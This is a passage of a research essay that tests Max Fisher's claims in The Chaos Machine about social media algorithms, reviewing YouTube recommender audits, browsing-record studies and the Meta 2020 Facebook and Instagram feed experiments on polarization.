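# Empirical challenges to Max Fisher's claims about algorithmic radicalization and polarization

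## What does The Chaos Machine claim, and what would test it?

*The Chaos Machine* is a 2022 book by the journalist Max Fisher about how social media affects its users and politics. Fisher was then an international reporter for The New York Times, more familiar with wars and elections than with technology companies. In the prologue, which the radio programme Science Friday published online, he recounts that riots, new radical groups and odd conspiracy theories in the countries he covered kept leading back to social media (Fisher, in *How Big Tech's Obsession With Engagement Destabilized Society*). In 2018 he visited Facebook's headquarters carrying more than 1,400 pages of its internal documents, which a contract moderator had leaked to him.

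Fisher blames the platforms themselves, especially their recommenders and algorithmic feeds, for a danger that he, like many people, had first attributed to propagandists and foreign agents who misused them. A recommender picks the videos or posts that a platform suggests to a user. An algorithmic feed selects and orders posts by predicting what the user will respond to, whereas a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Fisher concludes that the technology "changes how we think, behave, and relate to one another", and that across billions of users it has changed society.

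The thesis is too broad for any single study to test. But it contains four narrower claims, about exposure, attitudes, remedies and violence, and researchers can examine each with different methods.

### The four claims

The exposure claim is that algorithms lead people to extreme material they would not otherwise have seen. In the prologue, Fisher writes that Facebook's recommenders promoted groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy movement, to huge numbers of users, apparently just because the content drew clicks. He made the same charge against YouTube in an NPR interview (transcript at WUSF, *Social media can inflame your emotions*), saying that someone who looks for information about vaccines is more useful to YouTube if the site shows them a community of worried mothers under threat. According to passages from the book that readers copied to Goodreads' *The Chaos Machine Quotes*, Guillaume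 Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, wrote a program that searched the site and then followed its recommendations. In 2015 and 2016, by his count, conspiracy videos made up 10 percent of the search results for Pope Francis and 85 percent of the recommended videos. The difference fits the exposure claim, but the searches were automated and anonymous, so the figures measure what YouTube offered rather than what people watched.

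One of the book's chapters is titled "The Rabbit Hole". Here the term means a path on which recommendations lead viewers step by step to more extreme material they did not seek. Other writers use it more loosely. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' site, defines a rabbit hole as a widening circle of related content, which need not get more extreme, and uses "radicalization pathway" for the kind that does. *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. A study can therefore report "rabbit holes" without supporting Fisher's claims.

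Fisher's claim about attitudes is that using these platforms makes people more polarized and more prone to outrage. In the fuller version of the NPR interview, MPR News' *How the polarizing effect of social media is speeding up*, he says that time on social media gives people a sharper view of the other party and "harsher views towards outgroups generally".

Fisher proposed a remedy when the interviewer, Ari Shapiro, asked about solutions. He said experts always gave him "some version of turning it off", meaning keeping the website but switching off the algorithm, the likes and the counters under each post. He said such a platform "could potentially" keep much of the good and reduce some of the harm. This is the easiest of the four claims to test, because researchers can move randomly chosen users to a chronological feed and compare them with everyone else. But such an experiment leaves the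 likes and counters in place, so it tests only part of his proposal.

The last claim is that platforms helped cause riots, attacks and mass killing in several countries. When Sri Lanka's government blocked social media during anti-Muslim riots, Fisher writes, "the mobs simply went home". He also argues that Facebook contributed to the genocide in Myanmar. Researchers can't assign riots at random, so the evidence has to come from comparing places and periods.

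### The mechanism

Platforms sell advertising, so their owners earn more when people stay longer. Engineers therefore program the ranking system to maximize a measure such as clicks, comments or hours watched (YouTube's goal was a billion hours a day by 2016), and the system learns from users' behaviour which posts increase it. Fisher argues that these systems came to promote moral outrage, without anyone in Silicon Valley intending it, because outrage and the feeling that one's own group is under threat hold attention better than anything else. He attributes this to evolution, arguing that our ancestors survived by winning approval within their group and defending it against outsiders.

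Users complete the feedback loop when they start to produce what the system promotes. An angry post gets likes and shares, and its author takes them as approval from friends and writes an angrier one next. Fisher draws here on *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, by the psychologists Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel (2020). MAD stands for motivation, attention and design. In Fisher's summary, motivation covers the social instincts that platforms hijack, attention covers the distorted picture of social norms that users get, and design covers the features that train and reward certain behaviour.

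There is decent evidence for the early steps. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* describes an experiment in which Brady and other researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users of Bluesky, a network that allows custom feeds, to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The feed that ranked posts by engagement showed more moral, emotional and in-group content than the chronological one, and 57.3 percent more political posts after the election. Engagement is also a poor guide to what people want. In a study that Stanford University (2026) reported, feeds drifted further from what users cared about as the algorithm got better at interpreting their behaviour. The researchers attributed this to people engaging more with content they disagree with, which is not the same as content that outrages them. Neither study shows that anyone's opinions changed.

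Fisher's account is inconsistent about why outrage spreads, and this matters for his remedy. In Hickey's newsletter interview, *Max Fisher on The Chaos Machine*, he said that outrage spreads because platforms pull it out and push it in front of a crowd, not because people respond to it. Yet in his own mechanism, platforms push outrage because people respond to it. If users pass outrage along without the platform's help, a chronological feed full of reshared posts will still carry plenty of it.

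### The 200-post example

Fisher illustrates the mechanism with a numerical example, which he read aloud on NPR. A user's network produces 200 posts a day, and the user has time for 100. Because the platform tilts towards outrage, the user sees the most outraged half. A year later the network produces 400 posts a day, but the user still has time for only 100 and sees the most outraged quarter. After another year the network produces 800, and the user sees the most outraged eighth.

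Suppose we line up each day's posts from calmest (0) to most outraged (100) and take the average position of the ones the user reads:

| Posts supplied | Posts read | What the user sees | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | most outraged half | 75 |
| 400 | 100 | most outraged quarter | 87.5 |
| 800 | 100 | most outraged eighth | about 94 |

The average position of all the posts is 50 in every row. So the user's friends haven't become any angrier, but they look angrier every year, and that is Fisher's point. (The steps do shrink, from 12.5 places to about 6, because a feed can't get more outraged than its most outraged posts.)

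The example works only if the platform ranks posts by outrage alone. Real feeds also weigh who wrote a post, how new it is and what the user has liked before, and many engaging posts are about babies or football. The example also requires that new posts contain the same mix of calm and anger as the old ones, and that the user neither scrolls past the angry posts nor unfollows the people who write them. Fisher qualifies the yearly doubling with "depending on how you measure it". Another version of the passage, on Goodreads, has "moral-emotional" where he read "outraged". That category is broader because it can include posts motivated by compassion.

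The yearly escalation that gives the passage its force depends on the assumption of strict ranking. Researchers writing in Scientific American reported that messages with moral-emotional words were 20 percent more likely to be shared on Twitter. Suppose half of all posts contain such words and a feed favours them by 20 percent. They would then fill at most 1.2/2.2 of the feed, or about 55 posts in 100, whereas under strict ranking they would fill all 100. If the advantage compounded over five rounds of sharing, it would grow to about 2.5 to 1, and such posts would fill about 71 places in 100. That is a real distortion, but if the feed's preference stays the same strength, repeatedly doubling the supply of posts barely changes the mix, so the distortion does not grow each year.

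The passage ends with the user becoming more outraged too. This is the claim about attitudes, and it needs separate evidence because none of the arithmetic is relevant to it.

### Fisher's qualifications

Shapiro asked about the millions of people who use social media daily without being radicalized. Fisher replied that for "the overwhelming majority of us, the effect is subtle", but in the next sentence he said that more time on social media makes people "significantly more polarized". It is hard to know what size of effect would fit both statements. In Science Friday's *Inside The 'Chaos Machine' Of Social Media* (2023), he offered a way to reconcile them, saying that the effect is subtle for any individual but changes society when billions of people experience it.

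Fisher does not treat the platforms as the sole cause of anything. In the prologue, he absolves Silicon Valley of the deep cultural polarization that existed before it. He told Hickey that political polarization has perhaps 30 causes that multiply one another, and that a product that worsens it "by 10 percent, by 30 percent, by 70 percent" matters even though it needs something to multiply. This is his answer to the companies' defence that they merely reflect society, and it's reasonable. But he doesn't choose between 10 percent and 70 percent, which call for very different policies. He told Science Friday that social media "was not the only cause" of what happened in Myanmar, and that it was too early to say which approach to regulation was right.

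It is less clear whether Fisher has answered the studies that contradict him. In the March 2023 Science Friday interview, he spoke of "mountains and mountains" of research showing that social media changes behaviour, but did not discuss any contrary findings. That August, the podcast Offline interviewed Joshua Tucker, a lead researcher on the experiments that academics ran with Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the 2020 election. Fisher appeared in the same episode, but the notes to Crooked Media's *How Facebook Changes Us, Influencer Riots, and AI Gets Funny* (2023) list him only for other topics, so they don't show whether he accepts the results.

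### What a test has to separate

People can see something without being persuaded by it, so a count of extreme videos can't measure persuasion. In a conversation published by the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, the researchers Ethan Zuckerman and Brendan Nyhan discuss a 2017 review of 49 field experiments on campaign contact in US general elections, which found an average persuasive effect of zero. This doesn't settle Fisher's case, because a leaflet or a phone call is much weaker exposure than years of daily scrolling.

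The next difficulty is establishing cause. Fisher cites a report on German political groups on Facebook, many of them extremist, in which 64 percent of members had joined at the system's suggestion. He infers that the algorithm "seemed to be responsible". It may have been, but some of those people might have found the groups anyway, and the exposure claim is about the ones who wouldn't have. Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues make the general point in *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes* that the behaviour of users and creators confounds the effect of YouTube's recommender. People with extreme tastes click on extreme videos, and the recommender then offers more, so extreme tastes and extreme recommendations occur together whichever came first. In a randomized experiment, chance alone decides who gets which feed, so the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference larger than chance would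 produce comes from the feed.

Studies also measure different kinds of polarization. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Someone who rates their own party 80 out of 100 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. Issue polarization is how far apart the supporters of different parties stand on policies such as taxes or immigration. Either can change without the other. Fisher's remarks about harsher views of the other party concern affective polarization, but the experiment he cites most confidently to Hickey, in which people left Facebook for four weeks, found its effect on issue polarization.

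Researchers usually give the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on a scale. If the SD of that warmth gap is 25 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. Other units can mislead. Fisher told Hickey that leaving Facebook reduced polarization by half as much as it had grown in 25 years, then spoke of everyone being "50 percent more polarized" than they would be without it, which is a different claim. If polarization rose from 40 to 50 on some scale, half the rise is 5 points, and people at 50 are only 11 percent more polarized than people at 45.

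Every estimate also has a margin of error. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value 95 percent of the time over many repeated studies. When the interval includes zero, the study has not detected an effect, which is weaker than showing that there is none. With 200 people in each of two groups, the interval runs to roughly 0.2 SD on either side of the estimate, so a result of zero is still compatible with an effect of 0.1. With 10,000 in each group, it runs to about 0.03, and a result of zero is then evidence against anything but a tiny average effect. Summaries tend to leave out this uncertainty. The introduction to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* suggests that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization", but the title of one of the papers under discussion makes the narrower claim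 that reshares "do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions".

Even a precise average may not show what happens to a few people. If everyone moves by 0.05 SD, society's average moves by 0.05 SD, and multiplying that effect by billions of users, as Fisher does, doesn't make the average bigger. But a small shift can add many people to the extremes. On a bell curve, about 135,000 people in every 100 million lie more than 3 SD above the average, and a shift of 0.05 SD moves about 24,000 more past that point. If a platform instead moves one user in a thousand by 2 SD and doesn't affect the rest, the average changes by 0.002 SD, which an experiment with 10,000 people in each group would almost certainly miss.

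## Does YouTube's recommender lead viewers to extremist videos or change their views?

### The evidence for a rabbit hole

Fisher's case against YouTube relies on the work of Jonas Kaiser and Adrian Rauchfleisch, communication researchers who mapped YouTube's recommendations from one channel to another. Such a map can show that extreme channels are a click or two from milder ones, but not how many people make those clicks or whether they would have found the extreme channels anyway.

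Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, sorted 349 channels into mainstream media and three political groups: the Intellectual Dark Web (academics and podcasters who discuss topics such as race and IQ), the alt-lite (who flirt with white-supremacist ideas but reject the label) and the alt-right (who embrace those ideas). Using more than 72 million comments, they identified users who had commented only on videos from the two milder groups and checked whether they later commented on alt-right videos.

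Many users who had commented only on the milder groups went on to comment on alt-right videos. About 1.25 million users commented only on the milder groups in 2017. Of those the researchers could still track in 2018, about 12 percent had commented on at least one alt-right video. That was more than 60,000 people, or about 5 percent of the original group. The rate was less than half as high among people who had commented only on mainstream media. About 40 percent of those commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on the milder groups.

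This is good evidence that part of the audience moved, but it doesn't show why. In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) also objected that few viewers comment (one Jordan Peterson video had 4.7 million views and ten thousand comments) and that people often comment on videos they dislike.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested the recommender by simulating viewers who followed its suggestions at random. A simulated viewer who started from an alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations reached an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With video recommendations, the rate was about once in 2,000. Even that rate is probably too high, because the simulation ignored the three-quarters or more of video recommendations that led outside the channels studied. So the recommender they observed in 2019 could hardly explain the movement of commenters in earlier years,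 unless it had worked very differently then.

Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, judged that six of seven studies of extremist content on YouTube implicated the recommender, but their standard was loose. One of the six reported, as its main result, that 9.2 percent of participants had watched a video from an extremist channel. That figure would be the same if all of them had found the videos by searching.

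### The dispute over anonymous data

Ledwich and Zaitsev reached the opposite conclusion. They classified 816 political channels, collected the recommendations shown beside each video, and weighted them by views to estimate how often people saw them. Mainstream channels of the centre and left had 22 million views a day, while the largest group outside the mainstream, channels that criticize "social justice warriors", had 5.6 million. Of the recommendations on those mainstream channels, 51 percent led to the same category, 18.2 percent to partisan left channels and 11 percent to partisan right ones. Recommendations from conspiracy videos to the partisan right, mainly Fox News and similar channels, outnumbered those in the other direction by 5.5 million. White-nationalist and conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations.

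In "Algorithmic Extremism", Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev concluded that YouTube's recommender "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist content. That conclusion is too strong. Recommendations can lead away from extreme channels on balance and still send some people towards them, and the claim that the recommender exposes viewers to extremism is about those people.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and others made the more serious objection that Ledwich and Zaitsev's data came from an anonymous account with no viewing history, so it could not show what YouTube recommends to users who have one. Ledwich and Zaitsev replied, correctly, that earlier studies had the same limit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected recommendations without personalization, as did Chaslot in his counts of conspiracy videos. So neither side had tested the personalized recommendations that most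 users see.

Ledwich and Zaitsev did not expect personalization to make a drastic difference. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) later found that recommendations tracked the viewing history differently when the viewer was logged out, which suggests that personalization makes some difference. Fisher himself has told people to use YouTube in incognito mode, which makes sense only if the harm comes from personalization. An audit records what a recommender suggests to test accounts or automated viewers. An audit that uses an anonymous account therefore examines YouTube in roughly the condition that Fisher considers safer.

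### What people watched

Browsing records avoid this problem because they come from real people with real histories. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. In an average month, about 335,000 Americans watched something from a far-right channel. People who mainly watched far-right news were 0.05 percent of users, and their share fell slightly after 2016. But far-right channels' share of viewing time rose from 0.17 to 0.30 percent, so a small audience was watching more.

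If the recommender were responsible, people should mostly arrive at far-right videos from other YouTube videos. They did so 36 percent of the time, and came from outside websites 41 percent of the time. The paper compares the 36 percent with all other routes, but one of those is YouTube's homepage, which is also full of recommendations. With the homepage's 8 percent added, the recommender could account for up to 44 percent of views of far-right videos, with some error from people who keep several tabs open. That share is large but not unusual. The same sum is 41 percent for centrist videos and 51 percent for left-leaning ones.

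If the recommender led viewers to far-right videos, those videos should also become more common the longer someone keeps watching. In sessions of 20 videos or more, they were about equally common throughout, with slightly more near the start. This test would miss a change that took months, and the evidence over months is more mixed. About 2 percent of the people who mainly watched "anti-woke" channels, a category that includes the Intellectual Dark Web, became mainly far-right viewers in the following month, while 6 percent of far-right viewers moved the other way. But the anti-woke audience was larger, so the numbers of people moving in each direction were closer than the percentages.

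These records don't include the recommendations that people saw and ignored. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, captured those too by having 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that saved the YouTube pages they saw between July and December 2020. They used experts' lists to identify extremist channels, such as David Duke's, and "alternative" ones, such as Steven Crowder's and Joe Rogan's. Over a median of 133 days, 15 percent of participants watched an alternative channel and 6 percent an extremist one.

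Only 0.6 percent of participants, or about seven people, accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. About 85 percent of extremist views came from people who subscribed to at least one such channel. Viewers arrived from outside YouTube for nearly half of extremist views, and alternative social networks such as Gab and 4chan preceded 9.3 percent of them, a large share for such small sites.

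Most participants had answered questions about race and gender in 2018, so Chen and colleagues could check whether those attitudes predicted what participants watched two years later. Hostility towards women was the best predictor. Their model predicts that someone with the lowest hostility score would watch extremist channels for 0.08 minutes a week, and someone with the highest score would watch for 51 minutes.

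They then counted rabbit holes by adding one condition at a time:

| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| ...which was more extreme than the channel they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| ...and to which they did not subscribe | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| ...and they subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

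For 1 percent of participants, such a step ended at an extremist channel. In a population of 100 million, that would be a million people in less than half a year, which is why Chen and colleagues don't treat the problem as solved. Their definition of a rabbit hole is generous in counting a single click, but its last two conditions may be too strict, since a person could have subscribed to an extremist channel after YouTube recommended it.

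Political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips offer a supply-and-demand explanation that fits these records. They argue that many people already wanted far-right content, and YouTube gave creators a cheap way to supply it and make money. On this view, the platform matters because it hosts and pays the creators, not because its recommender converts viewers.

Demand may not fully explain what people watch. Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, surveyed 1,100 Americans twice, a year apart, about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for their beliefs. They obtained usable viewing histories for 52 people who had become markedly more extreme and 286 who had not. The videos the first group watched contained 6.8 percent more angry language and 13 percent more language of grievance. Chandio and Nithyanand also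 found that what creators produced shaped what people watched more than the reverse. But 52 people is a small group, and selecting people for large changes between two surveys partly selects for random variation in their answers. That group's exposure to angry language also fell by 31 percent during the year, which does not fit well with the idea that ever angrier videos were making them more extreme.

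### Separating the recommender from the user

Neither browsing records nor ordinary audits can show what a person would have watched without following the recommender. Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed their "counterfactual bots" to estimate this. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers take the record of 120 videos that a real person watched in 2021 or 2022.
2. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watch the first 60. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
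3. One bot goes on to watch the 60 videos that the person actually watched next. The others follow the recommender instead. One always takes the top "up next" video, another picks at random from the sidebar, and the last picks at random from the homepage.
4. The researchers score how partisan each bot's last 60 videos were, and subtract the score of each recommender-following bot from that of the bot that copied the person.

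Bots that followed the recommender ended up with less partisan videos than the person chose, for all three types of recommendation. The baseline gap was 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. The recommender had the largest moderating effect for the most extreme viewers. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by a further 0.002 or 0.003, so it grew by about 0.05 for someone who had watched 20 of them.

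In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to videos a moderate person had watched. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

This is the best evidence against the exposure claim for the years it covers, but it doesn't compare YouTube with and without a recommender, because YouTube had recommended some of the videos that the real person watched next. The recommender helps someone who always picks the most extreme video in the sidebar, even though a bot that picks at random would drift back towards the centre. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and their records exclude viewing on phones.

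Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, obtained results that look less favourable to YouTube. They trained each of 100,000 automated accounts on videos of a single political slant, from very left to very right, and let it follow "up next" recommendations for 20 steps. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average score of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. This average could not rise much, because it covers only videos that score at least 0.6. The number of such videos is more informative, and it was 37 percent higher at the end of the 20 steps than at the start. Very-left accounts had no such increase.

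Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from "problematic" channels. These rose from 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth and then declined, and 36.1 percent of accounts received at least one. Even a 2 percent chance at each of 20 steps would lead about one viewer in three to such a channel. But the list of problematic channels is very broad, so an account that was recommended one was not necessarily recommended neo-Nazi videos. The list includes QAnon and white-nationalist channels, but also socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web, a category in which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had put Joe Rogan.

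The two sets of results are compatible. After Haroon and colleagues' accounts had watched only very-right videos, the first video on their homepage had a 65.5 percent chance of also being very right. That homepage is heavily slanted, but less so than the videos the account had been watching. Results from real users' accounts seem similar. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a study in which Brown and colleagues had people log in to their own accounts and follow recommendations by a fixed rule for more than 20 steps. The recommendations matched users' ideology only modestly, and leaned slightly to the right of centre for everyone.

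The recommender can also favour extremes from the start, without any escalation. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, sent bots with no history to the French news section of YouTube more than 12,000 times during the 2022 presidential campaign. Among videos by identifiable political figures, those of the far left and far right received nearly all the recommendations. The exact numbers are doubtful, because the paper gives 444,116 recommendations for far-left figures but only about 300,000 for all YouTube-native creators, a category that includes them. Still, the imbalance is very large on any of the paper's counts. It was present at the first step and grew only slightly afterwards. It may reflect who was making videos, since only five of the 1,000 most recommended sources belonged to the moderate left and two to the centre. The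 "far left" category also includes Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who won about 22 percent of the vote, so many of these recommendations were for a major candidate.

### Effects on attitudes

Liu and colleagues tested whether people's opinions would change if YouTube did recommend more slanted videos. They built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later, they returned to watch an opening video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations at a time. Some participants saw two recommendations for each side, while others saw three that took the same side as the video they had just watched. In the last experiment, the researchers assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, as in a rabbit hole.

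The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but did not detectably polarize their attitudes. The opening video did affect moderates' attitudes, so the videos could persuade at least some viewers.

How much this counts against Fisher depends on whether effects accumulate. The sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and having three matching recommendations instead of two adds only about one matching video per session for someone who picks at random. If each experiment had split about 2,200 people into two equal groups, its margin of error would be about 0.08 SD, and wider for subgroups such as moderates, so an effect of 0.03 SD would go undetected. An effect that small would hardly matter if it faded by the next day, but it could matter a great deal if it accumulated over a year of viewing. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects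 or effects on small, vulnerable groups. Their results do contradict the idea that slanted recommendations quickly radicalize ordinary viewers.

### The 2019 changes

Almost all the evidence in YouTube's favour dates from after the company announced a change to its recommendations in January 2019, so Fisher could be right about the YouTube of 2016 even if every later audit is correct. According to Chen and colleagues, YouTube said it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that watch time from recommendations of such videos had fallen by 50 percent, and by 70 percent for recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. Nobody outside YouTube had checked these figures against viewing records, but simulations by Marc Faddoul, Chaslot and Hany Farid also found that problematic recommendations became less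 common over this period.

Only two of the large studies have data from before YouTube changed its recommender, and their findings differ. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analyzed comments up to 2018 and found users moving towards the alt-right, but they collected recommendations only from May to July 2019, after the change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' browsing records cover three full years of the old recommender and show no drift towards more extreme videos within sessions, but they don't include what YouTube recommended. Liu and colleagues partly avoid the need for older data because they set the slant of the recommendations themselves, making it stronger than that of YouTube's current recommender.

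If the 70 percent cut that YouTube reported applied equally to the rabbit holes that Chen and colleagues counted in 2020, such rabbit holes would have made up about 0.03 percent of video visits under the old system, or one in 3,000. That would still be rare, but the estimate is rough because YouTube's "borderline" videos and the researchers' channel lists don't cover the same things.

The old recommender may have helped create the audience that later studies found. Chen and colleagues measured resentment in late 2018, after years in which YouTube could have influenced it. If the recommender led a viewer to an extremist channel in 2016 and the viewer then subscribed, that viewer would appear in their 2020 data as a resentful subscriber who sought the channel out.

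## Did changing Facebook and Instagram feeds change political attitudes?

In 2020, Meta agreed to work with a group of academics, which allowed them to change the feeds of real Facebook and Instagram users. Researchers who study YouTube from outside have to simulate viewers or build a copy of the site. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic side of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study and chose 15 more researchers to join them. Meta put invitations at the top of users' feeds, and nearly 200,000 people volunteered, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. The volunteers answered up to five surveys between August and December and let the researchers analyse their online activity.

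*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis and the text, and that Meta could not block publication. The academics registered their plans before they had any data, so they could not pick the most interesting-looking outcomes afterwards. But Meta paid for the study, and its employees were co-authors. The academics took no money for the work, though Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) disclose in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* that nine of them had other ties to the company, such as consulting work, grants or shares.

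Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration as its rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers" (both quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). If Wagner is right, the main worry is the questions the researchers didn't ask, not false results. For example, none of the project's published experiments changed the system that suggests groups to join, although much of Fisher's evidence about Facebook concerns that system.

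### Three changes to the feed

The results of the project's first three experiments came out in July 2023. Each experiment split about 23,000 Facebook users into a treatment group and a control group, and changed one feature of the treatment group's feed for three months around the election. The experiment closest to Fisher's proposed remedy also included about 21,000 people on Instagram.

In that experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People then used both platforms much less and spent some of that time on competitors. Iyer reports increases of 36 percent for TikTok and 20 percent for YouTube. On Facebook, the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, which fits Fisher's account of what the algorithm promotes. But people also saw more political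 content, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources, which Fisher also objects to, rose by more than two-thirds.

None of this significantly changed affective or issue polarization. One possible reason is that there wasn't much incivility to remove. In Nyhan and colleagues' control group, the average person saw 267 posts a day, and Facebook's classifier rated about 3 percent of them, or eight posts, as uncivil. Halving that removes four posts a day. (Incivility is not the same as moral outrage, since a polite post can be outraged, so this count may miss some of what Fisher has in mind.)

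Guess also led an experiment that removed every reshared post, whether it came from a friend, a group or a page. This complements the chronological feed experiment, which left viral posts in place. Participants saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but they spent only about 5 percent less time on Facebook. Again, there was no significant change in either kind of polarization or in support for political violence. Within the sample, people who saw no reshares knew less about recent news.

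Neither change did much to the political balance of the feed. Nyhan and colleagues altered it directly by lowering the rank of everything from friends, groups and pages that seemed to share the user's politics, including posts that had nothing to do with politics. The average participant then saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. The three experiments changed the mix on Facebook as follows:

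| Feed | Like-minded sources | Opposing sources | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | 29.2% |
| Fewer like-minded posts | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% |

Participants who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to interact with the ones they still saw. Their attitudes did not detectably change on any of eight main measures, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The largest of the eight estimates was a slight increase, rather than a decrease, in loyalty to their own side's candidates. Nyhan and colleagues also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little digital literacy, and none of their 272 estimates was significant.

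These experiments could have missed small effects. Nyhan and colleagues rule out effects larger than 0.12 SD on all eight measures, and larger than about 0.1 SD on affective polarization. The other two experiments had samples of almost the same size and weighted them in a similar way to represent Facebook's users, so their limits are probably close to 0.1 SD too. An effect just under 0.1 SD is small for one person, but not for a country. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so such an effect would equal more than four years of growth.

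### Do conservatives and liberals see different news?

A fourth paper from July 2023, led by Sandra González-Bailón, was an observational study of the political news links that 208 million American adults could have seen, did see and engaged with on Facebook. The researchers measured segregation with an index that is 0 if liberals and conservatives see the same sources in equal proportions and 1 if no source reaches both. When they grouped links by web domain, the index for what people saw was about 0.35. The index was higher for the posts the algorithm showed people than for all the posts it could have shown them, which suggests that ranking separates the two sides.

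Solomon Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, objects that this increase comes from grouping links by domain. If a liberal and a conservative watch politically opposed videos on YouTube, an analysis by domain counts them as seeing the same source, youtube.com. When González-Bailón and her co-authors analysed individual links, segregation was much higher overall, but on average it was no higher after ranking than before.

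Messing is not a neutral critic, because he used to work at Facebook and published research there that played down the algorithm's role. But he is right on this point, and the paper itself says that measuring by domain understates segregation. He also describes an exception. Segregation increased slightly after ranking for links that friends and pages shared, but a decrease for links in groups offset this.

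The data therefore show that the audience was divided, but not that feed ranking divided it. Most of the division already existed among the friends, pages and groups that people had chosen. But Facebook's other recommenders had suggested many of those, and the paper can't separate their influence from users' own preferences. The division was also lopsided. Fortune (2023) reported that 97 percent of the political news sources that fact-checkers had linked to misinformation were more popular with conservatives than with liberals.

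Science featured these papers on a cover that read "Wired to Split", while Meta's publicists presented them as clearing the company. Messing rejects both interpretations, and the results support neither.

### Leaving the platform altogether

Changing one feature of a feed is a weaker test than removing the platform. Deactivation experiments pay randomly chosen people to leave a platform for some weeks and compare them with people who stay. Hunt Allcott and three other economists ran one before the 2018 midterm elections and published it in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. Fisher's figure of half the 25-year rise in polarization comes from this experiment. When he gave Hickey the figure, he cautioned that social media had not necessarily caused half of the rise.

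The paper reports a fall of 0.16 SD in an overall index of polarization, compared with a rise of 0.38 SD in a different index between 1996 and 2018. The fall is 42 percent of the rise, so "half" is only a little high. The larger problem is that, as Messing points out, the first index includes how much news people saw from their own side, which most political scientists would treat as a possible cause of polarization, not a form of it. Without that item, the fall is no longer statistically significant.

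Measured separately, issue polarization fell by 0.10 SD, which was statistically significant, and affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, which was not. At 0.021 SD a year, affective polarization would have grown by about 0.53 SD in 25 years, so even if the 0.06 SD drop is real, it is about a ninth of that rise. Fisher acknowledged that the effect was on issues, but such an effect gives little support to his claim about harsher views of the other party.

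Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a much larger scale as part of the Meta project. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The rest received $25 to stay off for one week, so both groups left the platform and the comparison measured the effect of five extra weeks away.

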